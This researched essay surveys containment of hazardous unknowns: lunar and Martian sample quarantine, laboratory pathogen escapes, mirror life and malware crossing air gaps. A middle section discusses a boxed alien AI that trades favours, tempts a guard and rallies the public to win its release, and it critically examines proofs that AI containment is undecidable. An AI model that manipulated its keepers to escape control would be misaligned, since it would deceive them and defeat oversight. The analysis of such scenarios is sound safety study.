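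The good health of the people inside was also weak evidence. Time's *Space*, a news report from August 1969, describes 23 people in the crowded quarters. Even if all 23 had inhaled the dust and stayed well, that result would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a 12 per cent chance of illness per person exposed (0.88²³ is about 0.05). Their health also couldn't rule out a disease that takes longer than three weeks to appear.

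NASA then relaxed its precautions in stages. The Apollo 12 crew wore respirators instead of full isolation suits. Early in 1970 the interagency committee recommended ending quarantine for crews while keeping the samples contained, but a review by the National Academies found no reason to end it. NASA sensibly kept the quarantine for Apollo 14, because that crew was to bring back a deep core sample, which might differ from the surface dust that had already tested clean. NASA ended the quarantine on 28 April 1971, after negative tests on samples from three missions.

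### Samples from Mars

Mars once had flowing water, so life is more likely to be found there than it was on the Moon. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international body that sets planetary protection policy, classes missions that bring material back from such worlds as "restricted Earth return". The policy forbids a landing that would break the container. Hardware that has touched Mars must stay sealed on the way home, and unsterilised samples must remain contained until tests show they are safe. Engineers therefore have to break the chain of contact, so that no surface exposed to Martian dust meets the Earth's air. The Apollo capsule would not have met these rules, because its cabin was dusty and its hatch was opened to the air.

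In a 2012 report for the European Space Agency, the European Science Foundation proposed that the chance of releasing a single unsterilised particle 0.01 micrometres or more across should be less than one in a million. If engineers could show that they had no affordable way to meet that size limit, the foundation would consider raising it to 0.05 micrometres. It based these sizes on the smallest known viruses and on the virus-like particles that some bacteria use to exchange genes. The limit for unknown life is therefore based on known life, and it is hard to see what other basis was available.

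Nobody can check a one-in-a-million probability by trial, so engineers have to estimate the chance that each seal or weld fails and then combine the estimates. The accuracy of the result depends on their assumption that the failures are independent, which would be wrong if, for example, a hard landing could damage several seals at once.

The National Research Council drew mostly managerial lessons from Apollo. It wanted a rule that nobody could overrule planetary protection for operational convenience, and a quarantine plan without obvious gaps, so that staff would have a reason to respect it. It also recommended a simple facility and advised against reproducing Martian temperatures and pressures while handling samples, because Apollo's vacuum chamber had caused many of the worst problems with little benefit to the rocks. NASA eventually replaced the chamber with cabinets of nitrogen at slightly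 above room pressure. Any leak ran outwards, so the cabinets, like the clean bench described earlier, protected the rocks but not the people. Robotic missions avoid Apollo's hardest conflict because they have no crew who could drown or suffocate.

The United States currently has no way to bring its Mars samples to Earth. NASA's Perseverance rover has collected at least 33, according to Payload's *House Minibus Bill Would Kill Mars Sample Return*. Scientific American's *Mars sample that may contain evidence of life might never come home* reported that a spending package passed by the House of Representatives on 8 January 2026 removed almost all the money for fetching them. The Senate approved the package a week later. The law instead provides $110 million for Mars missions, partly to preserve the technology. Four senators call that too little in SpaceNews' *Senators seek increased funding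 for NASA Mars missions*. China plans to launch its own sample-return mission, Tianwen-3, around 2028 and to have the samples back around 2031. A Chinese laboratory may therefore be the first to handle Mars samples and test whether containment has improved since Houston.

Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs* reports that a specialist in invasive species and a former Pentagon strategist want NASA to build a containment laboratory on the Moon, so that the samples never come to Earth. The distance would be an excellent barrier as long as everything stayed there. If people ran the laboratory, however, they would eventually come home, and NASA would again have to decide what to do about an astronaut who fell ill. The Apollo rules put human life ahead of quarantine, so a patient with a medical emergency that the Apollo laboratory could not treat would have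 been taken out of containment just when infection looked most likely.

### A message from another civilisation

An unknown artefact could also arrive as pure data. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, consider a long radio message from a civilisation whose intentions are unknown. Analysts can print a short text or a simple picture and study it on paper, so it poses no technical problem, and any harm would come from its meaning. But a long message may contain diagrams and equations that nobody can work through by hand, or arrive compressed, with unpacking instructions that are themselves a program. Even TeX, a system for typesetting mathematics, is a full programming language, so a file that looks like a document can carry code.

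Earlier writers had proposed running a message from extraterrestrials on a quarantined computer. Hippke and Learned reply with the worst case they can think of, a message containing an AI that offers to answer questions. They imagine the computer in a box on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. Its keepers would still have to talk to the AI, since otherwise there would be no reason to run it. The AI might offer a cure for cancer in exchange for slightly more computing power, which would seem fair, and other trades would follow. It might also make an offer to a guard whose daughter is dying. If the public learned about the AI, some people might demand its release on religious or humanitarian grounds, and a democratic government might find that hard to refuse.

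From this they conclude that if the chance of escape in any period is above zero, the AI will get out eventually. This is true only under conditions they don't state. With a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of escape is about 63 per cent over a thousand years, but only about 1 per cent if the keepers destroy the computer after ten. Even in an endless experiment, escape is certain only if the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. If the risk halved every year from 0.1 per cent, the total would never reach 0.2 per cent. A real AI might well become more persuasive with practice, so there's no reason to expect the risk to shrink, but the conclusion requires evidence that it doesn't.

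Hippke and Learned are more convincing when they say that nobody can certify a complex message as safe. They leave two choices, to destroy the message or to take the risk. Despite this, they strongly encourage people to read it, because they believe the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large. In practice there may be no choice, since no government can contain a message that is sent repeatedly and that amateurs can pick up.

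### What undecidability rules out

Their argument is about human weakness, but a theorem seems to lead to the same conclusion. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, a program could run it on its own code and then do the opposite of what the procedure predicted. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

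*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) applies the halting problem to AI. Suppose a procedure could always determine correctly whether running a program would harm people. Take a harmless program T, and write a new program that runs T and, if T ever stops, does something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when T stops, so the procedure would also determine whether T stops. Turing showed that no procedure can do that for every T, so a perfect harm detector can't exist. A system that predicts what an AI will do, and blocks it whenever the result would be harmful, therefore can't be correct in every case.

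The proof is sound, but it covers less than the title suggests. It rules out a single procedure that gives a correct answer for every possible program. An analyst can still prove that a particular program is harmless, and this is easy for many short programs. A checker can also reject everything it can't prove safe, which excludes many harmless programs but never admits a harmful one. Anyone can find out what a program does in its first billion steps by running it that far, provided it runs somewhere it can do no damage.

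Physical separation addresses that last condition without having to predict what the program will do. In the proof, the new program needs some way to hurt people, such as a network connection or a screen that somebody reads. In a sealed box with no path to the outside, it can run any computation without affecting anything outside. Undecidability therefore limits inspection and is, if anything, a reason to rely on physical separation.

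Results still have to be inspected before they leave containment. If a result is a program that somebody intends to run, the inspectors face Turing's problem again. They can avoid it by allowing out only short answers in a fixed format, but then they learn less. Even a one-word answer can be a lie that leads someone to do something foolish. Theorems about programs can't tell us how people will react to what they read, so Hippke and Learned's worry about the guard seems to me more practical.

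### Mirror life

The researchers who might have created mirror life argued that nobody should. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves. Natural proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. Nobody has made one, and in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, December 2024), Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues estimated that it would take at least another decade and a great deal of money. Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell herself and gave the project up.

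Immune systems detect bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses that prey on bacteria attach to them in the same way. Both might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, because its molecules are reversed. It could then grow in people, animals and plants with little resistance, and spread through soil and water with few natural enemies. It would have trouble feeding, since much of the available food would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and a mirror version of a photosynthetic bacterium could make its own food.

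Starting at high containment and stepping down would be a poor way to study mirror bacteria, because people make mistakes even in a BSL-4 laboratory, and the consequences of one mistake might be permanent. Biologists can also build containment into the organism, for example by making it depend on a nutrient that only the laboratory supplies. But evolution can sometimes undo such a change, and anyone who had learned to make the safe version could make one without the safeguard. Adamala and her colleagues therefore recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Researchers can get much of that evidence by studying individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce.

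Critics answer that the danger is speculative and remote, and that restrictions could hinder useful chemistry. The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, which makes them attractive as drugs. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who builds mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in September 2025 against letting fears about a distant organism hold back research on mirror molecules. Adamala and her colleagues also want that research to continue, so the two sides differ mainly over where to stop. The hardest case is a mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins, because it would make mirror drugs much easier to produce but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell.

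Scientists discussed the question at a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, and in January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists included mirror life among the biological threats in its annual Doomsday Clock statement. The US policy of July 2026 on gain-of-function research applies similar reasoning to different organisms. Refusing to create something is possible only before it exists, so it was never an option for the Moon rocks and would not be one for a message that had already arrived from space.

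## How have pathogens escaped from laboratories?

The Apollo laboratory leaked, but as far as anyone knows it held nothing harmful. Leaks from laboratories that work with known pathogens have killed people, and in many cases investigators worked out how the pathogen escaped. A pathogen can leave in the air, through drains and other waste, in material that staff wrongly believe they have inactivated, inside an infected worker, or in a parcel. Some escapes combine several of these routes. Researchers still disagree about where the 1977 influenza and COVID-19 came from, so neither is included here.

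### Escapes through the air

Janet Parker, a 40-year-old medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, fell ill with smallpox in August 1978. The last natural case had occurred in Somalia the year before. Henry Bedson, who ran the university's smallpox laboratory, found the virus in her samples on 24 August. Parker worked on the floor above his laboratory, according to Medical Independent's *on the results of laboratory accidents* (2021). She died on 11 September. Her mother, who also caught the disease but survived, is the last person known to have had smallpox, according to *Cases of high consequence infectious diseases identified in the UK, 1962–2023*. Bedson killed himself during the outbreak.

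Shooter (1980), in *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox*, traced the virus to a strain that Bedson's laboratory had handled in late July. His team considered personal contact and contaminated equipment, but thought it most likely that air had carried the virus up a service duct to a room where Parker made telephone calls. The government received the report in December 1978 but published it only in July 1980, when no legal obstacle remained. In the meantime, the safety regulator prosecuted the university and lost, after the defence challenged the duct theory. Mortimer (2018) calls the laboratory's accommodation inadequate and reports that a later book by Mark Pallen offers a new explanation. There is strong evidence that the virus came from the laboratory, but nobody has established how it got upstairs, so Birmingham can only provisionally be classed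 as an airborne escape.

There is much better evidence of how anthrax escaped in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died there in the spring of 1979, and officials blamed infected meat. Matthew Meselson and colleagues visited the city after the Soviet Union fell and published their findings in *Science* in 1994. They interviewed survivors and relatives of the dead, and mapped where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from a military microbiology plant. Livestock had died in villages further along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction that day. Infected meat from a market was unlikely to have produced this pattern. The team estimated that the plant had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram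 of spores.

It is less certain which barrier failed. Ken Alibek, who later held a senior post in the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote that workers had removed a clogged exhaust filter and that the next shift started the machinery without a replacement. He wasn't there at the time, and the authorities have never published an inquiry that would confirm his account.

The escape at Lanzhou, in north-west China, infected far more people. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports that in mid-2019 a factory making a vaccine against *Brucella*, a bacterium that mainly infects livestock, used expired disinfectant, which did not kill all the bacteria in the exhaust from the fermentation tanks. The wind carried live bacteria over the neighbourhood, and the escape came to light months later when people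 at a veterinary institute downwind tested positive. Blacksell and colleagues count 10,528 infections. The figure comes from antibody tests, so it presumably includes people who never felt ill, but brucellosis can cause fever and joint pain for months.

The leaks in Sverdlovsk and Lanzhou both came from production plants, which grow pathogens in much larger quantities than a research laboratory needs. If the exhaust treatment fails in such a plant, enough pathogen can escape to infect people streets away.

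### A shared drain at Pirbright

In August 2007 a farmer in Surrey, in southern England, reported sick cattle, and tests found foot-and-mouth disease. The virus belonged to a 1960s strain that no longer circulated among animals but that laboratories still used. The government-funded Institute for Animal Health and a vaccine company, Merial, both worked with it at a shared site in Pirbright, a few kilometres from the farm.

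Both organisations disinfected their waste water before it entered a shared drain, which took it to a second treatment plant on the same site. Official investigators concluded that some virus had probably survived the first treatment and leaked from the drain before it reached the second. The pipes were old and damaged, and heavy rain in July had flooded the site. Lorries from a building project then probably carried contaminated mud along the road past the first farm. The disease reached eight farms. The authorities slaughtered the animals on them and banned livestock movements across the country.

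The designers had provided two treatments in series, like the two filters in a BSL-4 exhaust. The second could act only on virus that reached it, so the pipe between them also had to contain the virus, and nobody maintained that pipe properly. The institute, the company and the government had discussed replacing the pipes for years without settling who would pay. Shared services are often poorly maintained because each user can reasonably think that maintenance is somebody else's job.

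### Infected staff

Many laboratories kept the coronavirus that causes SARS, a severe respiratory disease, for research after the 2003 epidemic ended. In the following months, infected workers carried it out of laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. According to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, the infections in Singapore and Beijing came from BSL-3 laboratories and the one in Taipei from a BSL-4 laboratory.

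The student who fell ill in Singapore in August 2003 was studying West Nile virus, which mosquitoes spread. Investigators found that the laboratory had contaminated his samples with the SARS virus. He had therefore taken precautions against a different disease, and doctors had to consider SARS in a patient who had not knowingly worked with it. Blacksell and colleagues list 84 people who were exposed, and nobody else caught SARS.

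The researcher in Taipei knew which pathogen he was handling. In December 2003 he noticed that waste had leaked in a chamber attached to a sealed cabinet. He sprayed it with alcohol, waited a few minutes, and opened the chamber to clean up. He then flew to a conference in Singapore, fell ill after his return, and stayed at home for several days before going to hospital. Again, nobody else became infected, although Blacksell and colleagues count 74 exposures.

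The virus that escaped from the national virology institute in Beijing did spread. A graduate student there fell ill in the spring of 2004 and travelled home by train. Her mother, who nursed her, caught SARS and died, and a hospital nurse in Beijing passed the virus to relatives and others. Blacksell and colleagues counted 747 people exposed and 11 infected. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* indicates that four of the 11 caught it at the institute, which would mean the other seven caught it outside. As far as anyone knew, the student had not worked with live virus. Investigators suspected that colleagues had tried to inactivate the virus, failed, and then used it in an ordinary laboratory.

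SARS was relatively easy to stop because people were most infectious several days after their symptoms began, which gave hospitals time to isolate them. Contact tracing would be much less effective against a virus that spreads before people feel ill.

### Live anthrax in the post

The Beijing institute's error probably affected a few rooms, but a similar one by the US Army affected laboratories in several countries. For about a decade, Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, supplied anthrax spores to laboratories developing detectors and tests. It used radiation to kill the spores, checked a sample for survivors, and shipped the rest as harmless. In May 2015 a company in Maryland grew live anthrax from one of these shipments and told the CDC. The Pentagon eventually traced shipments to almost 200 laboratories in every American state and several other countries. Nobody fell ill,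 though some people took antibiotics as a precaution.

A Pentagon review found that staff had irradiated batches of different sizes and concentrations without establishing the dose each needed. They had also tested too little of each batch, and sometimes tested it too soon. When investigators retested Dugway's stored batches, roughly half still contained live spores.

The parcels probably held up well, but their contents were falsely labeled "inactivated." That error removed every later barrier, because it led Dugway to use ordinary carriers and the recipients to use ordinary benches.

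Similar mistakes account for four of the 16 escapes that Blacksell and colleagues found between 2000 and 2021. Besides the one at Dugway, a British government laboratory posted live anthrax in 2012, and a CDC laboratory passed on anthrax it wrongly thought was dead in 2014. Earlier that year, another CDC laboratory had contaminated a mild influenza virus with the dangerous H5N1 strain and sent it to a poultry laboratory. None of the four mistakes made anybody ill.

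### High containment and trusted steps

The table below shows how strictly each laboratory was contained and which step people wrongly trusted. For Birmingham and Sverdlovsk, the last column gives the most common explanation.

| Escape | Containment | Step that people trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, 1978 | A smallpox room in a shared building, before the four US levels existed | The separation between the floors |
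| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | A military plant; no published level | Filtering of the exhaust |
| Singapore, 2003 | BSL-3 | The identity of the West Nile samples |
| Taipei, 2003 | BSL-4 | Disinfection of a spill |
| Beijing, 2004 | BSL-3, then probably an ordinary room | Inactivation |
| Pirbright, 2007 | The strictest UK category for animal pathogens | Disinfection of waste water and the pipe that followed |
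| Dugway, found in 2015 | BSL-3, then no special containment | Inactivation |
| Lanzhou, 2019 | A vaccine factory | Disinfection of the exhaust |

High containment doesn't prevent every escape, but the pathogen rarely broke through a barrier that was working as designed. At Taipei, the sealed cabinet held until the researcher opened it. In most of the other cases, the pathogen escaped at a point where staff had stopped taking precautions because they believed they had already dealt with it. To find its greatest risks, a laboratory could start by checking the places where staff take off their gloves.

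The table can't show whether higher containment levels are safer than lower ones. Laboratories at the top levels handle the pathogens most likely to cause a memorable outbreak, so their failures are over-represented in any collection of famous cases.

### What the counts show

Blacksell and colleagues searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, and three specialist databases for reports in English, Chinese or German. They found 164 reports and kept the 94 that described infections in enough detail. In those reports, 309 people caught 51 different pathogens in laboratories, and eight of the people died. Blacksell and colleagues counted the 16 escapes separately. In 12 of them the pathogen got past the secondary barrier, and in the other four it got out of its primary container but stayed inside the laboratory.

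Most of the infections had little to do with the laboratories discussed so far. Half of the 309 infections were cases of *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, and 109 of those cases belonged to a single American outbreak among students and staff in teaching and clinical laboratories. Some of the people infected were children who lived with someone from the laboratory. Pathogens in the second-lowest of the four risk groups caused 251 infections, and those in the highest group caused three. Far more people work with the milder pathogens, and they may also take less care.

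In the United States, laboratories must report any release of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, including one that only exposes a worker. The Federal Select Agent Program's latest annual report, for 2024, lists 273 reports, 231 of which involved somebody being exposed at work. Laboratories provided 945 people with check-ups, monitoring or preventive drugs, and nobody fell ill. For 2023, the program lists 215 reports and one exposure that led to illness. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives 639 reports and 11 infections for the years from 2004 to 2010, with no deaths and no spread to others.

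Of the 273 reports, 190 came from laboratories not registered with the programme, mostly ones that test patients' samples without knowing what is in them. These laboratories accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical attention. The 230 registered organisations made the other 83 reports, or about one a year for every three organisations. Those reports involved 69 people who received medical attention, out of 8,902 with permission to handle the listed material. Most of the exposures therefore happened in laboratories where staff did not know they had a dangerous pathogen. Hospitals probably can't avoid this, since they need to test a sample to find out what is in it.

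The absence of illness in 2024 could also easily be luck. If the number of people with access throughout the earlier period was about the same as in 2010, when it was 10,639, then 11 infections in seven years comes to about 1.5 per 10,000 people a year. At that rate, the 8,902 people approved in 2024 would be expected to have about 1.3 infections, with about a 27 per cent chance of none. The calculation is crude, because some people with permission hardly ever enter the laboratory and some of the 11 infections may have happened elsewhere.

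The programme also states that no laboratory worker has died from work with listed pathogens in a regulated laboratory since 2003. That excludes Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist in Chicago who died in 2009 from a weakened strain of the plague bacterium, which the regulations exempted because it seemed harmless. He had an undiagnosed condition that gave him too much iron, which the weakened strain lacked. The regulators had relied on the weakening to make the strain safe, much as Dugway had relied on radiation.

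### How much is human error?

Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69.3 per cent of the infections to procedural errors. This figure depends heavily on one species, *Salmonella* Typhimurium, which accounts for 150 of the roughly 214 infections in this category. Without that species, procedural errors explain 64 of 155 infections, or about 41 per cent. People often cite figures like the 69.3 per cent as evidence that the equipment works and the staff are at fault.

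Procedural error is a very broad category. It includes suspected breaches as well as proven ones, and covers inadequate training and the wrong choice of equipment, for which managers are usually responsible. Blacksell and colleagues attributed ten of the 16 escapes, including Dugway, to procedural error and one, Pirbright, to engineering, and stated no cause for the other five. An investigator could reasonably have classified either Dugway or Pirbright the other way. People had left the pipes at Pirbright unrepaired, and the procedure at Dugway was itself inadequate, so staff who followed it perfectly would still have sent out live anthrax.

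Experience doesn't seem to offer much protection against laboratory infections. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) examined nine incidents that led to infections. Most of the people affected were highly educated and had worked with pathogens for years. The study has no comparable figures for workers who stayed well, so it can't show that experienced staff are at greater risk, but it suggests that accidents don't happen mainly to beginners.

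Better equipment can sometimes make an error impossible. In an early study of laboratory typhoid, which Blacksell and colleagues cite, 16 of the 23 infections with a known cause came from sucking liquid into a glass tube by mouth. Universities still taught this technique in the 1970s. The Medical Independent columnist recalls his boss swearing at him for using it a few weeks before the Birmingham outbreak, then showing him how to use a rubber bulb. Even a careless worker won't swallow the bacteria when using a bulb. A laboratory that records such an infection as human error may overlook that a cheap rubber bulb would have prevented it.

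### What the counts leave out

In all eight escapes in the table, the first public sign was a sick patient, sick cattle, a customer's test or infections at a neighbouring institute, rather than an alarm or a routine check at the laboratory. This is partly because leaks that laboratories catch early don't become famous. But it also means that an escape will usually stay unknown if it harms nobody and no outsider happens to test for it.

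Even infections are easy to miss. A microbiologist with diarrhoea may have caught it in the laboratory or from a meal, and Blacksell and colleagues point out that the two are especially hard to tell apart when a disease is already common outside. People who suspect the laboratory may also have reasons not to report it. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds every earlier list of cases incomplete, partly because the cases are self-reported. According to *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific*, the cause of an infection often remains unknown even after someone reports it.

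Totals of laboratory-acquired infections depend on where researchers look. Of the 309 infections that Blacksell and colleagues found, 166 came from nine online reports and 143 from 85 papers in scientific journals. The United States had 77 per cent of the infections, which surely reflects how much American laboratories publish as well as how many accidents they have. A newer review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, covers 2000 to 2024 and includes 712 infections from 250 reports. Its three extra years can hardly explain why it has more than twice as many infections, so most of the difference presumably comes from a different search.

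The definition of an escape matters as much. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 reported laboratory leaks that led to outbreaks among the public, dating back to at least 1955. Most of the 16 escapes in the earlier review caused no outbreak, and neither number measures how often laboratories leak.

To measure that, researchers would need to know how much work was done without an accident, preferably in hours and by type of procedure. Hardly anyone records this. A survey published in 1951 contacted about 5,000 American laboratories directly and found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. That is more than four times the worldwide total that Blacksell and colleagues found in published reports for two recent decades. They think laboratories may well have become safer. That is probably right, but a survey and a search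 of published reports are too different to show by how much. Analysts who estimate the risk of a pandemic per laboratory-year face the same lack of data.

### Open investigations in 2025 and 2026

On 25 and 26 November 2025, two wild boar infected with African swine fever were found dead a few hundred metres from CReSA, an animal-health laboratory near Barcelona. Spain had not had a case for more than three decades. The laboratory had been testing a vaccine on pigs with a modified form of the virus. Its carcass digester, which uses heat and chemicals to turn infected animals into sterile waste, had failed after a storm on 6 November. On 5 December, the Spanish agriculture ministry suggested that the virus might have escaped from a laboratory, and it then set up an expert committee.

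The committee's preliminary findings fit poorly with an escape through the digester. According to El País' *El enigma del brote de peste porcina africana en Barcelona* (2026), European Union veterinarians chose 81 of the laboratory's samples for genetic testing, and none had the markers of the outbreak virus. Some of the dead boar also seemed to have been infected before November. But the tests could cover only material in the inventory the laboratory supplied, and the infections were centred on the laboratory. The committee said it was too early to settle on an origin. When the newspaper asked what had happened to the digester, a spokeswoman for the laboratory said this was private information.

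Libertad Digital's *Nuevo registro en el laboratorio de la Generalidad* reported on 1 July 2026 that police had searched the laboratory under a court order for a second time. Twelve months into the outbreak, its origin was still unknown, according to Interempresas' *Un año de dudas y pérdidas de 1.000 millones de euros*. By then almost 460 animals had tested positive, but the disease had not reached any farms.

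Even less information is available about the 2026 death of Daria Shipilova, who worked at a plague research institute in Irkutsk, Siberia. Russian officials say that she died of severe pneumonia of unknown origin, that it was not plague, and that the institute had no biosecurity incident. Some Russian media and local officials had mentioned plague. *Russia's plague lab mystery* (Young, 2026) reported on 27 October, more than three weeks after the death, that the authorities still hadn't disclosed what caused the pneumonia or explained why they had reportedly put about 200 of her contacts under quarantine or observation.

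## What is an air gap, and what has crossed one?

An air-gapped computer can't leak through drains or infect people through the air, as a biological laboratory can, but it still needs software updates, and people still want its results. In nearly every publicly known case of hostile code crossing an air gap, a person carried the code across on a USB drive, usually without knowing it. Researchers have also sent data across air gaps using sound, light, heat and radio waves, but nobody has publicly documented an attacker doing so.

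### Building the gap

An organisation enforces an air gap by disconnecting network cables, disabling wireless interfaces and forbidding USB connections, according to *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024). Mordechai Guri, of Ben-Gurion University in Israel, has spent more than a decade looking for ways to cross air gaps. Removing wireless hardware is safer than switching it off, because software can switch it back on, and the software in a containment laboratory can't be trusted. The same applies to microphones and speakers. Guri calls removing or disabling them "audio-gapping" in *SmartAttack* (2025).

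Electronic equipment also gives off radio energy when the currents inside it change. In 1943 a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that a distant oscilloscope, which draws electrical signals on a screen, jumped whenever an army cipher machine scrambled a letter. Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* describes how Bell's engineers then tested a working cipher centre from a building across the street, about 80 feet away. After a few hours of listening, they could read roughly three-quarters of its messages, although nobody had tampered with the machines. The United States gave this kind of leak the codename TEMPEST and still builds its most secret rooms to prevent it.

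Builders can guard against such leaks with distance or metal. Under the military practice of red-black separation, they keep equipment that handles secrets several metres away from any radio receiver. They can also put the computer, or the whole room, in a Faraday cage, an enclosure of conducting metal. Copper foil blocked the signal from Guri's test computers, though he considers such enclosures too expensive for general use. Slowly changing magnetic fields pass through an ordinary cage more easily than radio waves do, and *COVID-bit* (2022) refers to several proposals for using these fields to leak data from a caged computer.

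The power cable also leaves the room. A computer draws more current when it works harder, and someone with a sensor on the building's wiring can measure the difference. Strict installations therefore filter the mains supply or give the isolated machines their own power source. Staff may bring a telephone into an American secure room only with an official's approval.

### Updates in, results out

An isolated computer needs new software from time to time. A technician usually downloads the update on a connected machine and checks its digital signature, a code that confirms who issued the file and that nobody has altered it since. The technician then scans the file on a separate computer, copies it to a clean disk and carries the disk to the isolated computer.

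Each of these steps can let something through. The connected machine may already have an infection that copies itself to every disk plugged into it. The scanner has to open a file to inspect it, so a malicious file can attack the scanner. A valid signature shows where an update came from, but a supplier whose systems have been breached may sign the intruder's code. A USB drive also contains a small processor with its own program, which an ordinary file scan doesn't examine.

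Refusing all updates isn't safe either. The security company ESET (2021) counted more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcut files, all of which Microsoft had patched in the preceding decade. A computer that received no updates in that time still has them. Staff must therefore choose between carrying in files that might be malicious and running software with known flaws.

Results are harder to handle than updates in a containment laboratory, because the artefact may have written part of them. A drive carried both in and out works as a two-way network link with a long delay. The laboratory can break that link by never letting a drive leave once it has entered, and by sending results out on paper. A person can read all of the about 3,000 characters on a printed page, but not a file of several gigabytes.

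A data diode replaces the carried disk with a cable that works in only one direction. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source at the sending end and a light sensor at the receiving end. The receiving end has no light source, so a software error there can't make it send anything back. Ordinary network software relies on replies to confirm that each piece of data has arrived. A diode can't carry replies, so the sender repeats the data or adds extra bits that let the receiver repair errors, but it gets no confirmation that the message arrived.

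A power station can point its diode outwards, so that engineers in the office see the readings but nobody outside can send a command. An intelligence agency can point one inwards, to bring in news without letting secrets out. Neither arrangement suits a containment laboratory very well. An inward diode keeps the artefact contained but gives the analysts no results, and it will deliver a hostile update as readily as a good one. An outward diode gives the artefact a fast way out. A laboratory that installs both has built a two-way connection and is relying on whatever filters it puts at each end.

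### agent.btz and Stuxnet

In 2008 a worm called agent.btz, which spread on removable media such as USB drives, infected computers of the US Department of Defense. According to reports that Guri cites, it reached classified networks. People carried data between unclassified and classified networks as part of their jobs. *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives* (LampLighter, 2026) reposts parts of a column from the technology site The Register about air crews who did this with CDs and USB drives to plan missions in Afghanistan. A ban on carrying such media would have stopped the worm, but also the planning. Some analysts attribute agent.btz to Turla, a group that Western governments link to Russia, but ESET notes that others aren't convinced.

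Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet worm in 2010. It spread on USB drives, and a flaw in Windows let it run without anyone opening it. According to Hindustan Times, Iran had most of the infections. The worm's makers built it to attack a particular industrial control system, and most experts believe the target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The air gap cut the makers off from the worm once it was inside, but they had expected this and put the instructions for the sabotage in the worm itself.

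### Seventeen toolkits

ESET compared all the toolkits for attacking air-gapped networks that were publicly known by 2021, and counted 17, built over a 15-year period. All of them targeted Windows and used USB drives to move data in or out. More than three-quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on an older Windows feature that ran programs from a drive automatically. ESET found no case, actual or suspected, in which attackers used sound, light, radio or any similar channel.

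Most of the toolkits started on an ordinary internet-connected computer, which the attackers infected by e-mail or another common method. When someone plugged in a USB drive, the malware copied itself onto it. When that person, unaware of the infection, later used the drive on the isolated network, the malware ran there, collected files and hid them on the drive for the trip back. A rarer type used no internet-connected computer, and ESET concludes that someone on site must have prepared the drives and collected the data.

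About half of the toolkits could only send information out. Their makers had to decide in advance which files to steal, and couldn't correct mistakes or update the program. The others could also receive commands, though most accepted only a few simple ones. An air gap that fails to prevent espionage therefore still makes it slow and inflexible.

Isolation also makes an infection harder to find. Security companies discover much of the malware they know about through reports that their products send back to them, and an isolated computer sends none. Several of the toolkits were in use for years before anyone exposed them.

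### Crossings since 2021

*GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (ESET, 2024) describes attacks by a spying group, GoldenJackal, on a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and on a European Union government organisation between May 2022 and March 2024. USB drives again carried the code across the air gap. In the later attack, the group divided the work among its victims' computers. Some collected files, others passed on commands, and others sent the stolen material out, so the group could replace one part without rebuilding the rest.

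The security company Zscaler discovered another campaign, Ruby Jumper, in December 2025. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, attributes it with high confidence to APT37, a group backed by North Korea. One tool used removable drives to carry commands in and data out, and another spread the infection by disguising itself as the user's files. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks*, five of the campaign's six tools were previously undocumented. Park describes what the tools could do but doesn't identify an isolated network they stole data from, so the evidence that they crossed an air gap is weaker than for GoldenJackal.

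In a case that became public in June 2026, intruders reached an isolated part of a large organisation's network without using carried media. The security company Sygnia investigated the breach and found that this part had no direct connection to the internet. Mitchell (2026), in *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016*, reports that the intruders, whom Sygnia links to China, first took over internet-facing servers, then moved to internal web servers and from there into the isolated part. ThaiCERT's *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026) reports that they stayed for up to ten years.

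The organisation's supposedly separate network was only partly isolated, because it exchanged traffic with machines that were online. The lack of an internet connection did little to stop the intruders, but it made them harder to remove. They had replaced the programs that check passwords, and the repair team couldn't simply download clean copies. Sygnia had to build a test laboratory and match the replacements to each server, because a mistake could have locked the administrators out.

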